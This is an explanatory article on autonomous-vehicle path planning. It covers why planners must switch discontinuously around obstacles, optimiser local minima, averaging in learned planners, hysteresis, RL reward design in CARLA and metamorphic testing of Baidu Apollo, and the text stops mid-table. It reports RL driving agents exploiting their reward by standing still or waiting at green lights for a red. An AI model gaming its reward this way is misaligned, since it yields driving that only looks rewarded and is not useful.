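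Any sensible planner drives straight on when the obstacle is 3 metres away on either side. This alone means that the planned path must jump as the obstacle's position changes, if the car has to get past. Let *f(y)* be the car's sideways position as it passes an obstacle at sideways position *y*. At *y* = −3, the car is 3 metres to the left of the obstacle, so *f(y)* − *y* is 3. At *y* = 3, the difference is −3. If *f* is continuous, *f(y)* − *y* must equal zero somewhere in between, and there the car drives into the centre of the obstacle. The argument does not depend on cost, so it applies to planners of every kind.

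A planner could also stop. It could shorten its trajectory as the obstacle nears the line, halt in front of the obstacle at the tie, and lengthen the trajectory again as the obstacle moves away on the other side. Its output would vary continuously and never touch the obstacle, but near the tie the car would not complete its trip. A planner therefore has to give up continuity, safety or getting past the obstacle.

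In 2003 the mathematician Michael Farber proved a related theorem about rules that take a start and a goal and return a path between them. Such a rule is continuous if small changes in the start and goal change the path only slightly. Farber showed that a continuous rule for all pairs of points exists if and only if the free space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a single point without any part leaving the original space.

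To prove this, suppose there is a continuous rule, and fix the start at a point A. The rule then gives a path from A to every other point. If all the points slide back along their paths at the same time, the space shrinks to A. Conversely, suppose the space can shrink to A. As it shrinks, each point traces a path to A, so a continuous rule is to follow the start's path to A and then the goal's path in reverse.

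A stretch of road with a van against the kerb is contractible if we ignore the car's heading. A cone in the middle of the road makes it non-contractible, because a loop around the cone cannot shrink to a point without crossing the cone. Farber also counted how many separate continuous rules a planner needs to cover every case. It needs two in a plane with one obstacle and three in a plane with two or more.

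The theorem assumes that the free space is connected, and it leaves out path cost and the limits on a car's motion. It also varies the start and the goal while the obstacles stay fixed, so it does not directly cover the case where someone moves a cone. The argument with *f(y)* covers that case.

### How an optimiser gets stuck

A numerical optimiser that improves its path by small steps may instead fail to switch sides when it should. Suppose the obstacle starts at *y* = −0.5, where the left side is better, and drifts to *y* = 0.5. If the optimiser begins each cycle from its previous plan, it stays on the left throughout. Its final path has a cost of 6.25, although one with a cost of 2.25 is available on the right. To reach that path, it would have to pass through positions between −1.5 and 2.5 metres, which are all too close to the obstacle.

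Replacing the hard limit with a penalty does not solve this. Suppose the cost is the square of the sideways position plus ten times the square of any shortfall in clearance. At *y* = 0.5, the cost has a minimum of about 5.7 on the left and about 2.0 on the right, and rises to about 40 between them. An optimiser that only moves downhill stays on whichever side of the obstacle's centre it starts, so starting paths 2 centimetres apart can lead to results 3.6 metres apart. This optimiser can therefore flip too, but where it flips depends on its starting path rather than on where the two sides' costs are equal.

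The obstacle's position can also make the search fail outright. In *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, Vemprala and Kapoor (2020) ran a planner of this type on a flat map, placing a single obstacle in each cell of a grid in turn. The planner failed for some positions. They attributed these failures to ambiguous gradients, which leave the optimiser with no direction to follow when the pushes to the left and right cancel. For other positions, the planner found a solution but needed many more steps.

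The number of steps depends on the condition number, which is the ratio of the cost's strongest curvature to its weakest. A high ratio means the cost forms a long, narrow valley, and simple downhill steps zigzag across it. In the standard textbook case, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 5 steps when the ratio is 4 and about 115 when it is 100. A planner with a tenth of a second to plan may run out of time before it reaches the minimum.

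Vemprala and Kapoor exploited this with a second robot that tried to disrupt the first one's planning. It had access to the map and the first robot's movements, but not to the cost function. It searched for positions that would turn the first robot furthest from its course, on the assumption that a large turn is a sign of poor conditioning. This caused failures in two drone planners, with more than one optimisation method. But a large turn can also mean that there are two good paths. In the worked example, the path jumps by 4 metres even though the cost on each side has the same, moderate curvature everywhere. The experiment shows that awkwardly placed obstacles can make an optimiser fail, but it gives little evidence of how often cars meet such obstacles by chance.

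The usual remedy is to start the optimiser from a good initial path. Han and colleagues write that sampling-based methods, in which they include lattices, can avoid local minima but must trade computing time against trajectory quality. One reason simplified vehicle models produce poor starting paths, according to Bergman and colleagues, is that the path may pass an obstacle on a side where the real vehicle has no drivable path, and refining it would then not help.

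### Why networks average

A neural network that learns from human drivers meets the same two sides in another form. Suppose that the obstacle is exactly on the line and that half of the recorded drivers passed 2 metres to the left and half 2 metres to the right. Training often minimises the squared error, which is the average squared distance between the network's output *x* and what the drivers did:

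$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+2)^2 = x^2 + 4$$

The minimum is at *x* = 0, the centre of the obstacle, where the error is 4. Either of the safe paths has an error of 8. Training found the function's only minimum, so the unsafe path results from the choice of error measure rather than from getting stuck in a local minimum.

The output is still unsafe when the split is uneven. If 90% of the drivers went left, the average is 1.6 metres to the left, 0.4 metres short of the required clearance. Any mixture of the two sides falls short. Minimising the absolute distance instead of its square gives the median, so a 90% majority would produce a safe path on the left. With an even split, however, every position from 2 metres left to 2 metres right, including the obstacle's centre, has the same error.

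Part of the problem remains even if every driver takes the better side, so that the data contain a clean jump at *y* = 0. Ordinary neural networks compute continuous functions, so as the obstacle moves past *y* = 0, a network that outputs a single path has to move that path from one side to the other through the obstacle. The network can make this crossing steep, but can't avoid it. If moving the obstacle by 1 centimetre shifts the path by at most 1 metre, the range of obstacle positions with too little clearance is at least 4 centimetres wide. A test with randomly placed obstacles could easily miss a range that narrow.

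### Networks with several outputs

A network that can output only one path averages the drivers' choices, but designers can avoid this by having it output several candidate paths, each with a score. During training, only the candidate closest to the driver's path is moved towards it. If drivers split evenly between passing 2 metres to the left and 2 metres to the right, two candidates settle on those two paths and the error falls to zero. The planner then follows the candidate with the highest score.

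The scores can vary continuously while the choice between them jumps, so the network can produce the discontinuity that the problem requires. Tang and Hauser also separated the choice from the continuous outputs. They sorted example trajectories into groups within which they vary smoothly, trained a network on each group, and trained a classifier to choose among the networks.

Another option is to output a probability distribution over paths. For the even split, this could be two bell curves centred 2 metres to the left and right of the obstacle's centre. If each has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a path through the centre is less than a billionth as likely as one at either peak. The planner must still pick a peak or draw a sample, because the mean path runs through the obstacle's centre. A single bell curve would not help, because the best fit peaks at the obstacle's centre, with a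 standard deviation of 2 metres.

Generative networks produce a distribution indirectly, by turning random noise into a path. In the same scene, different noise can give paths that pass an obstacle on different sides. If the path depends continuously on the noise, some noise values must give paths in between. Training can make those values rare, and the planner can discard any candidate that hits something. A planner that produces only one path has no alternative if that path hits something.

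Networks with several outputs solve the averaging problem but have other weaknesses. A candidate that is never the closest to any driver's path gets no training, so all the useful candidates may end up on one side. Drawing a new sample in every cycle makes the car switch paths at random. Taking the highest score is steadier, but near a tie the scores may be 51% and 49% in one cycle and the reverse in the next, so the chosen path can flip, as it can with a planner that searches.

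### Keeping the previous side

A planner can reduce flips by keeping its previous side unless the other side is better by a set margin. Engineers call this hysteresis. With a margin of 0.5, a planner on the left switches only when 8*y* exceeds 0.5, or *y* exceeds 0.0625. It switches back only when *y* is below −0.0625.

| Obstacle position *y* (m) | Cost on the left | Cost on the right | Lowest-cost planner | Optimiser started on the left | Planner on the left with a margin of 0.5 |
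|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 3.96 | 4.04 | left | left | left |
| +0.01 | 4.04 | 3.96 | right | left | left |
| +0.05 | 4.20 | 3.80 | right | left | left |
| +0.10 | 4.41 | 3.61 | right | left | right |
| +0.50 | 6.25 | 2.25 | right | left | right |

The steadiness means that the planner sometimes keeps a worse path than it needs to. Just before it switches, it uses a path that scores 4.25 (lower is better), about 13% higher than the 3.75 it could have achieved. The car moves 12.5 centimetres further sideways than it has to, which a passenger would hardly notice.

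In return, the margin makes the planner much less sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose the obstacle is exactly at the tie, and each measurement of its position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. At ten plans a second, a planner with no margin changes side about five times a second. A margin of 0.5 reduces this to about once every five seconds, and a margin of 1 to about once every two hours. Real measurement errors tend to persist from one cycle to the next, so these figures are only a rough guide to the margin's effect.

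A moving car often has some hysteresis without any explicit margin. If the cost counts only the sideways movement still to come, a car that has already moved 1 metre to the left needs 1 + *y* metres to pass on the left and 3 − *y* on the right. The two sides now tie at *y* = 1, so every metre the car moves towards one side shifts the tie by a metre in favour of that side. A planner that measures cost from the lane's centre lacks this effect unless it also penalises changes of direction.

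With hysteresis, the planner can still flip, and its choice also depends on its previous path. At *y* = 0.05, it stays on whichever side it was on before, so two tests of the same scene can give different paths. Too large a margin also leaves the planner stuck, like the local optimiser. With a margin of 4, it would stay on the left until *y* reached 0.5 and end up with the same 6.25. But hysteresis lets the designer set the largest loss in advance, whereas a local optimiser has no such limit.

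### Correcting the common contrast

Cheng and colleagues contrast traditional and learned planners in the related-work section of *Decictor*, but they do not test this contrast. They support the claim that machine-learning planners fall into local minima with three citations, all of which describe numerical optimisers.

*Robust Online Path Planning for Autonomous Vehicle Using Sequential Quadratic Programming* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a method that replaces the real problem with a simpler one that is accurate near the current path, solves that, moves to the solution and repeats. This method can stop at a local minimum. *Path planning algorithms in the autonomous driving system* (Reda, Onsy and colleagues, 2024) describes the planner as having two stages, one that finds a collision-free guide line and one that uses it to refine the path. Neither stage involves training.

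*Distributed Cooperative Path-Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Human Driver Trajectories* (Viana and Aouf, 2018) plans an overtaking manoeuvre for three vehicles on a three-lane road. A model predicts what the human-driven car will do, and the planner uses mixed-integer quadratic programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can represent choices such as which side to pass on. A solver that runs to completion either examines each combination of choices or proves that it can't be the best. This makes it one of the few methods that do not get stuck on the wrong side, although the time it needs can grow steeply with the number of choices.

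In the third work, Zhang and colleagues developed a planner for Apollo, the system that Cheng and colleagues later tested. Like Apollo's earlier planner, it uses quadratic programming to adjust a path within a fixed corridor. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the best solution in the corridor. If the planner gets stuck, this happens earlier, when it chooses the corridor.

In their survey, Reda and colleagues put all three works under optimisation-based methods, which they count as traditional. Cheng and colleagues cite this survey in the same paragraph as the contrast. Reda and colleagues link local minima to potential fields, another traditional method, in which the goal attracts the car and obstacles repel it, so the car can stop where the two forces balance. In their conclusion, they give different drawbacks for supervised learning, mainly that it needs a lot of training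 data and that retraining a network takes time.

The claim about traditional planners is closer to the truth but too broad. Reda and colleagues write that A* and the similar Dijkstra algorithm always give discontinuous paths. This is right only if "discontinuous" means kinked, and only before the path is smoothed. Judging by their titles, two of the four works that Cheng and colleagues cite here present a version of hybrid A* and a sampling method for vehicles that cannot move sideways. Both kinds of method exist partly to avoid paths that a car can't follow.

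Some of the contrast still holds after these corrections. Paths from grids and random trees often have kinks. On the road, local minima mainly trap numerical optimisers, while for learned planners they are a problem during training. Once trained, a network with a single output tends to have almost the opposite problem to discontinuity, because it blends two good paths where it should jump from one to the other.

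The correction also changes where to look for the cause of a bad decision in Apollo. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, a hand-written decision tree first selects the lanes the car may use. A search then ranks the ways around each obstacle by the car's estimated position and the space available. It starts with the widest feasible one and tries another only if that one fails further along the road. Suppose the ranking depended only on width, and the road extended 6 metres to the left of the car's line and 4 metres to the right. With the obstacle at *y* = 0.5, the left passage would be 5.5 metres wide and the right one 4.5. The search would choose the left passage, and the optimiser would then find the best path through it, at a cost of 6.25, even though the best path on the right has a cost of 2.25.

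## Training experiments: how learned planners settle on poor driving

Cheng and colleagues claim that learned planners fall into local minima, but the works they cite for this describe numerical optimisers, so the claim needs evidence from training. The most direct evidence comes from *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025). When they changed one training setting, the planner's score fell from 34 out of 100 to 2, and it did not drive at all on many routes. Planners that imitate human drivers can also learn to stand still, but mostly for other reasons.

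### Getting stuck in training and on the road

A neural network's output depends on its weights, the numbers it uses to combine its inputs. The final planner in *CaRL* has about 2 million of them. Training starts with largely random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step, the program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect an objective, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it:

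$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *J* for the objective and *α* for the step size. In imitation learning, a higher *J* means that the planner's actions differ less, on average, from those of the recorded drivers. In reinforcement learning, *J* is the total reward the planner can expect, with later rewards discounted, as Li and colleagues explain. Training can get stuck in a local minimum with either objective, and researchers use that term even when they are maximising a reward.

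If an optimiser gets stuck on a path that passes a van on the wrong side, the plan is bad in that scene, but a different starting path could fix it in the next cycle. A network that got stuck in training uses the same weights in every scene, so the fault affects every decision. Extra computing time on the road does not help because the network no longer searches for better weights, so only more training can change them.

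Poor driving after training does not prove that the search got stuck. There are three main explanations, and they call for different remedies:

- A local minimum: better weights exist for the same objective, and a different start or different settings can reach them.
- A faulty objective: the highest-scoring weights drive badly, so better optimisation does not help and may do harm.
- Missing data: the training examples leave out situations that the car gets into, and adding them improves the driving.

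Training can also end too early. This is easy to mistake for a local minimum, because in both cases the objective is lower than it could be.

### How PPO trains a planner

The planners in *CaRL* learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out the mathematics. In outline, PPO repeats four steps:

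1. The current network drives in a simulator. It outputs probabilities for different steering and acceleration commands, and the program draws one at random, so the car tries a variety of actions.
2. A second network predicts the total reward from each situation. The advantage *A* of an action is how much better the result was than this prediction.
3. The program adjusts the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
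4. After a few passes through the recorded data, the program discards them and collects new data.

PPO limits how far the network can change before it collects new data. If *ρ* is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps *ρ* within the stated range and *ε* is usually 0.1 or 0.2. Suppose that the old network braked gently with a probability of 20%, and that this turned out well. With *ε* at 0.1, the objective stops rising once the probability passes 22%.

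A mini-batch is the set of recorded moments that the program averages over to calculate one adjustment. If the moments are independent, increasing the mini-batch from 256 to 1,024 halves the random error in the average. Large mini-batches also let many simulators and processors share the work, which makes it practical to train on far more data.

### Roach's reward and CaRL's reward

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, trained a planner called Roach in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their reward at each step is a sum:

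$$r = 1 - \frac{|s - s^*|}{6} - 0.5\,d - \varphi - 0.1\,c + r_{end}$$

Here *s* is the car's speed and *s\** is the desired speed, both in metres per second. A hand-written rule sets *s\** to 6 on a clear road and lowers it towards 0 as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light. The distance from the centre of the route is *d*, in metres, and the heading error is *φ*, in radians. The value of *c* is 1 if the steering has just changed noticeably and 0 otherwise. The final term is −1 when a failure ends the drive, with a further loss equal to the car's speed for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls an earlier reward of this kind "somewhat supervisory", because it teaches the planner how fast to drive and which path to follow.

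Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward for progress:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route completed during the step. Each factor *p* is 1 if the car drives properly and lower if it speeds, strays from the lane's centre, comes too close to a collision or gives an uncomfortable ride. Driving on the pavement or in oncoming lanes makes the product zero. A major failure such as a collision ends the drive, and *T* is 1 for collisions and running red lights and 0 otherwise. The whole route is worth at most 100.

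### The mini-batch experiment

Jaeger and colleagues trained planners with both rewards and tested them on 36 routes in CARLA. Each route was 1 to 2 kilometres long and had 5 to 21 dangerous traffic situations. The planners received perfect perception data. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

| Reward used in training | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
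|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Each score averages five training runs with different random seeds, and the team evaluated every run three times. The ranges are standard deviations across runs. The fall from 34 to 2 is far too large to be chance. CaRL's lead of 38 to 34, with each reward at its better setting, is much less certain because the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points.

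### Why standing still earned reward

With Roach's reward and the larger mini-batch, the planner did not drive on many routes. The formula shows why this can be attractive early in training. A car standing in the centre of its lane on a clear road scores 0 per step, because it gets nothing for speed but has no position or heading penalty. Perfect driving scores 1. A beginner that moves at 3 m/s, 1 metre off centre and pointing 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) off course, scores

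$$0.5 - 0.5 - 0.2 = -0.2$$

Learning to accelerate before learning to steer therefore lowers the reward, and a crash at that speed subtracts another 4. Roach's training ends a drive with a penalty of 1 if the car barely moves for 90 seconds. But with ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 90 seconds away counts for only about a ten-thousandth of its value.

Under CaRL's reward, standing still also scores 0, but a planner that still drives badly early in training scores slightly more for as long as it moves forward in its lane.

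Some planners trained with Roach's reward also learned to wait at green lights for the next red. A car standing at a red light scores 1 per step, as much as a car driving perfectly. Suppose the light stays green for another 5 seconds and then turns red for a long time. A car that waits gets nothing for 50 steps and then 1 per step. After discounting, this is worth about 61% of perfect driving (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), with no risk of a crash. Waiting is therefore better for any planner that would average less than 0.61 per step by driving on. Waiting earns nothing under CaRL's reward, because a stationary car completes none of the route.

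In many runs, the planner eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but some of the habit remained. One fully trained planner slowed the car from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed so that the light would turn red before the car arrived.

### Local minimum or faulty reward

The planner that did not drive was probably stuck in a local minimum, since the runs with a mini-batch of 256 reached better weights for the same reward. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth the optimisation and so make it more prone to local minima, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

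Training may also have ended too early. By the end, the planner had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, so it was still improving. The team enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much data before each round of adjustments. If both runs used the same 10 million recorded moments, the larger mini-batch allowed about 39,000 adjustments instead of 156,000. CaRL's reward did better despite the same reduction, so fewer adjustments do not always ruin training, but there may have been too few for Roach's reward. A score of 2 can also have other causes, since Roach's original settings gave the same score when the team only raised the learning rate (the step size *α*) and changed its schedule.

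A further experiment supports the local minimum explanation. Jaeger and colleagues trained a planner for the nuPlan simulator with a reward that added separate terms for safety, speed and comfort to progress. A stationary car again scored well on most terms, but this planner learned to drive well. They attribute this to nuPlan's scenes, which start with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, and to the replayed traffic, which can hit a car that stops. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same reward made driving worse. The two simulators differ in other ways, but these results would be expected if the starting situation determines whether training escapes the local minimum.

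Waiting at green lights also fits the label, since many runs escaped it without any change to the reward. But the reward is partly responsible, because standing at a red light earns as much as making progress. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes an earlier reward that came with a rule ending a drive if the car stopped without an obstacle or a red light. Such a rule would discourage waiting at a green light.

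A faulty objective causes other problems in Roach's driving. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues report that on multi-lane roads it slows down for cars in neighbouring lanes, because the rule that sets the desired speed counts them as obstacles. Slowing down in this way earns the highest reward, so more successful training would strengthen the behaviour. Roach's training also ends a drive if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from a route planned in advance by an A* search. The planner must therefore change lanes where the route does, even if it has to stop on a fast road and wait for a gap.

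### What more data achieved

CaRL's driving score was 31 when it trained on 10 million recorded moments with a mini-batch of 1,024. With 300 million moments and a mini-batch of 16,384, the same design scored 64, averaged over three training runs. The larger run took a week on a machine with eight GPUs. The final planner still missed motorway exits, and cars running red lights sometimes hit it from behind.

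A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, scored 73 on the same routes. It receives the type and settings of each dangerous situation in advance and has special rules for some of them. No real car has that information, so the comparison doesn't show that rules are better in general. Roach with its original settings scored 22, but it trained on only 10 million moments, so the 42-point gap combines the effects of the reward, the settings and 30 times as much data.

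The planner still learned some bad habits with a better reward. At first, its input showed the route's exact lane, and it usually followed that lane even though the reward allowed others, which led to crashes when it changed lanes at the preset points. The team then drew the route only inside junctions and gave the planner a wider view. Collisions with vehicles fell by about a third, but the planner often took wrong turns, and the share of the route it completed fell from 94% to 63%. The large training run raised this to 82%.

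*LEAD* (2025) describes a similar shortcut in imitation learning. Networks learn to steer straight towards the next navigation point, which helps them return to the route after drifting off it.

### Imitation and unfamiliar situations

An imitation planner trains on situations that an expert driver encountered, but on the road its own actions affect which situations it meets next. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Suppose a network points the car 1 degree too far left at 10 m/s. The car is 35 centimetres off its line after two seconds and 87 centimetres off after five. If the recorded drivers never strayed more than 30 centimetres, the network has no example of how to get back, and its next error may be larger.

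This is a clear case of missing data. A standard remedy is DAgger, a 2011 method in which the network drives, an expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, and the answers are added to the training data. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes that manual labelling makes DAgger hard to scale.

The mismatch persists in recent systems. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that SimLingo, a learned driving model, comes much closer to collisions in simulation than the driving in its training data does. According to *LaWanle* (2026), developers still do most of the later training of end-to-end models on recorded situations rather than on situations the models get into themselves.

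More training on recordings can do harm. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to drive in simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. Among comparable versions, the one with longer imitation training matched human trajectories most closely, but it also added the most scenes that scored zero because the car was at fault. The change in the overall score was too small to be conclusive. A local minimum cannot explain the extra failures, because the planner had become better at predicting what the human did.

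### Copying the previous action

Drivers' actions change slowly in recorded data, so a network can predict most of them by copying the previous one. If a driver starts or stops braking once every 10 seconds and the data contain ten records a second, a network that always repeats the driver's previous action is right 99% of the time. It is wrong only when the driver changes action, which is when the decision matters most. When the network drives the car, it repeats its own previous action instead, so it may never start to brake.

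*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains that a network that can see a brake light on the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, although braking is what turns the light on. The paper also cites an experiment with two networks of the same design, only one of which received the car's past positions. That network predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989, but when it drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions against the other's 3.38.

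More recent work still faces this problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that planners can get competitive scores using only the car's own motion and the navigation instructions. To address this, *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) makes one part of the network plan from the surroundings alone. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes two planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, whose training sometimes hides the car's own state or the vehicle ahead.

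A local minimum cannot be the main cause, because the planner predicts better but drives worse. Much of the problem is missing data, since expert recordings contain few cases where the driver had to correct a wrong previous action. The training objective also contributes because it gives the rare moments when the driver changes action no more weight than any others.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, note that some attribute such failures to distribution shift rather than to confusion about causes, and that no specific remedy has been shown to work across the different forms. *MOON* (2026) studied robots that follow written directions and tend to continue on a wrong course. Most of the harm remained when the researchers replaced the visual history with copies of the current image or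 with noise, so the history's content cannot fully explain it.

Guo and colleagues also prove that one such shortcut comes from the training set-up. They train a small network to correct a large one that controls a robot arm. The small network's target is the human operator's action minus the large network's action. If the small network receives the large network's action as an input, it can cancel that action and has to learn the operator's whole action by itself. This shortcut solves the training problem exactly, however much data there is, so Guo and colleagues remove the input instead of collecting more examples.

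### Staying stopped

A car that waits for a minute at a red light produces 600 records of standing still and perhaps one of starting to move. A network trained on such data may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Codevilla and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, called this the inertia problem and measured it in the CARLA simulator. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an expert program. With more training data, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stayed still, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. Also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

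Missing data is again the best label, but the data lacked variety rather than quantity. More hours of similar driving mostly strengthened the link between being stopped and staying stopped.

The inertia problem also makes decisions less robust. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that moving traffic could get a stuck car going again, but that the car stayed stopped on an empty road. Whether the car drove on could therefore depend on the movement of another vehicle, even one that had never been in its way.

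### Late braking and random seeds

Even with good data and perfect optimisation, a planner may brake too late because of its training objective. *Beyond Planning* (2026) considers situations in which a driver might either stop or continue. If training penalises errors in both directions equally, the best single prediction is the median, so the planner plans to stop only when the probability of stopping exceeds 50%. The paper proposes penalising going too far four times as heavily as stopping too short, which lowers the threshold to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If there is a 30% chance that the driver would stop, the best prediction is to drive on under the original objective and to brake under the new one.

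The closest evidence of local minima in imitation learning comes from varying the random seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks with the same data and settings but different seeds. One often ran into other vehicles, while the other often stopped when there was no danger. Across 12 training runs, they estimated that success rates in dense traffic could vary by up to 42%. They suggest that the seed may determine which minimum training reaches. If one network had a clearly higher training error, it would have settled in a worse minimum. But if both had the same error, the training objective scored reckless and overcautious driving equally.

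## Scene-change tests on Baidu Apollo: when a harmless object changes the route

*Decictor* describes the most direct test of how easily a finished planner leaves a good path that is still open, which experiments on how learned planners acquire poor behavior don't measure. The test used Apollo, a traditional planner. Cheng and colleagues started with scenes in which Apollo took the best path, added cars and traffic cones that did not block it, and looked for runs in which Apollo took a different path. Across six traffic situations, they found an average of 63.9 such runs and unanimously judged an average of 38.7 of them non-optimal.

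### Testing without a known best path

A tester normally needs to know the right path before calling another one wrong. For most traffic scenes, nobody has worked out the right path, and people may disagree about it. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafePlanner* that a car behind a stationary vehicle may reasonably wait, change lane, or pull out briefly and return.

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs with each other, so a tester can find errors without knowing the correct output. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a program computes a function that should always increase. If it returns a larger value for 3 than for 5, it contains an error.

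*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists several such rules for driving, for example that the car should slow down when day changes to night or when a pedestrian appears ahead. Another rule requires a car that is already avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering the same when the tester adds more road users. Taken literally, this would penalise a planner for steering around a new pedestrian in its way. The rule works only if the tester controls where the new road users can go, and most of *Decictor*'s design deals with this.

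The definition of robustness can be written in symbols. Let *s* be a seed scene in which Apollo takes the best path, *τ(s)* that path, and *δ(s)* the scene after a harmless change. Apollo is robust in this scene if

$$\text{overlap}\big(\tau(s),\,\tau(\delta(s))\big) > 0.6 \quad \text{for every harmless change } \delta$$

A change is harmless if the ego vehicle could still drive the path *τ(s)* in the new scene. One counterexample shows that the planner is not robust, but no number of passed tests shows that it is, because the number of possible changes is unlimited.

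### How the search works

The team chose six seed scenes and checked by hand that Apollo's path in each was the best available. Four of them are a left turn, a right turn, lane following and a U-turn, on a map of real roads that comes with Apollo. From each seed scene, the program repeats these steps:

1. Take four scenes, which at the start are copies of the seed, and change each one by adding a car or cone, or by removing one that an earlier round added.
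2. Let Apollo drive through each changed scene in a simulator, and set aside any run that does not reach the destination.
3. Compare Apollo's path with its path in the seed scene, and flag the run if the two overlap too little.
4. From the old scenes and the new ones that were not flagged, keep the four in which Apollo's driving differs most from the seed run.

The program never removes a road user that was in the seed scene, because this could open up a better path.

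The program gives an added car a new position every two seconds. It works out the area the car could reach in that time, given its top speed and steering. It then removes the areas that the ego vehicle and every other road user covered during the same two seconds of the seed run, and picks a random point in what remains. For example, an ego vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres of road in two seconds. The added car must stay off that stretch for those two seconds but may use it before or after. A cone does not move, so the program must place it clear of the whole path.

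Cheng and colleagues also checked each changed scene by replaying the ego vehicle's old path in it, and discarded the scene if the car could no longer complete its trip. An average of 97.9% of changes passed, compared with 69.2% when the program placed cars and cones without restrictions, and 77.2% when it kept added objects clear of other road users only at single instants and ignored the movement in between. A time step longer than two seconds makes the changes even safer, but the added cars then stay so far from the ego vehicle that they rarely affect its decisions.

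The replay shows that the old path is drivable, which is slightly weaker than showing that it is still the best. If a cone stands 20 centimetres from the edge of the ego vehicle's old path, the replay succeeds, but a planner that gives weight to clearance could reasonably choose a different path.

### Comparing two paths

Two runs never follow exactly the same line, so the comparison has to allow for small differences. Cheng and colleagues divide the map into square cells 2 metres wide and list the cells that each path enters. The overlap is the number of cells that both paths enter, divided by the number that at least one of them enters:

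$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_{seed} \cap C_{new}|}{|C_{seed} \cup C_{new}|}$$

Suppose the seed path covers 50 cells, and the new path shares 35 of these and adds 15 others. Together they cover 65 cells, so the overlap is 35/65, or 0.54, and the program flags the run because this is below the threshold of 0.6. Two paths of equal length must share more than three quarters of their cells to avoid being flagged. If each covers 50 cells, they must share at least 38.

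The measure misses short detours on long routes. The same 15-cell detour on a route of 100 cells gives an overlap of 85/115, or 0.74, so the program would not flag it.

Small sideways shifts can have the opposite effect. On a straight road parallel to the grid, a path shifted half a metre to one side has a 25% chance of crossing a cell boundary. If it does, the overlap drops to zero, even though a passenger would consider it the same route.

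The comparison also doesn't measure time. A car that waits for no reason and then follows its old path enters the same cells as before, so its overlap is 1 and the test can't detect the wait. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Decision Optimality of Autonomous Driving via Metamorphic Testing* (2024), gives needless waiting at a clear junction as an example of a poor decision.

### What guides the search

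The method uses the overlap to flag runs and a finer score to choose which scenes to develop further. The first part of the score is the average distance from each point on the new path to the nearest point on the seed path. If half of Apollo's new path is in the next lane, 3.5 metres away, and the rest follows the seed path, this average is 1.75 metres.

The second part compares speed, acceleration and heading in the two runs using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A slight change in heading may not move the path much, but it can be a sign that one more cone would change the decision.

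Both parts of the score help. The search flagged 63.9 runs with the full score, 48.2 with path distance alone, and 48.6 with only the comparison of speed, acceleration and heading. With the overlap itself as the score, it flagged 35.0, no better than the 35.4 from choosing scenes at random. This is probably because many small deviations stay within the same 2-metre cells, so the overlap doesn't help the search identify scenes that are getting closer to a detour.

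Removing objects also mattered. When the program could only add them, the scenes filled up, Apollo failed to finish its trip more often, and the total fell to 41.2.

### What the test found

The experiment used Apollo 7.0 and its built-in simulator. The planner received the true positions of all objects, so camera and lidar errors could not affect its decisions. Each run had a four-hour limit, and the team repeated every experiment ten times, which is why the results are not whole numbers.

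For comparison, the team also made random harmless changes, which followed the same placement rules but without a score to guide the search.

| Seed scene | Flagged, guided search | Confirmed by all authors | Share confirmed | Flagged, random harmless changes |
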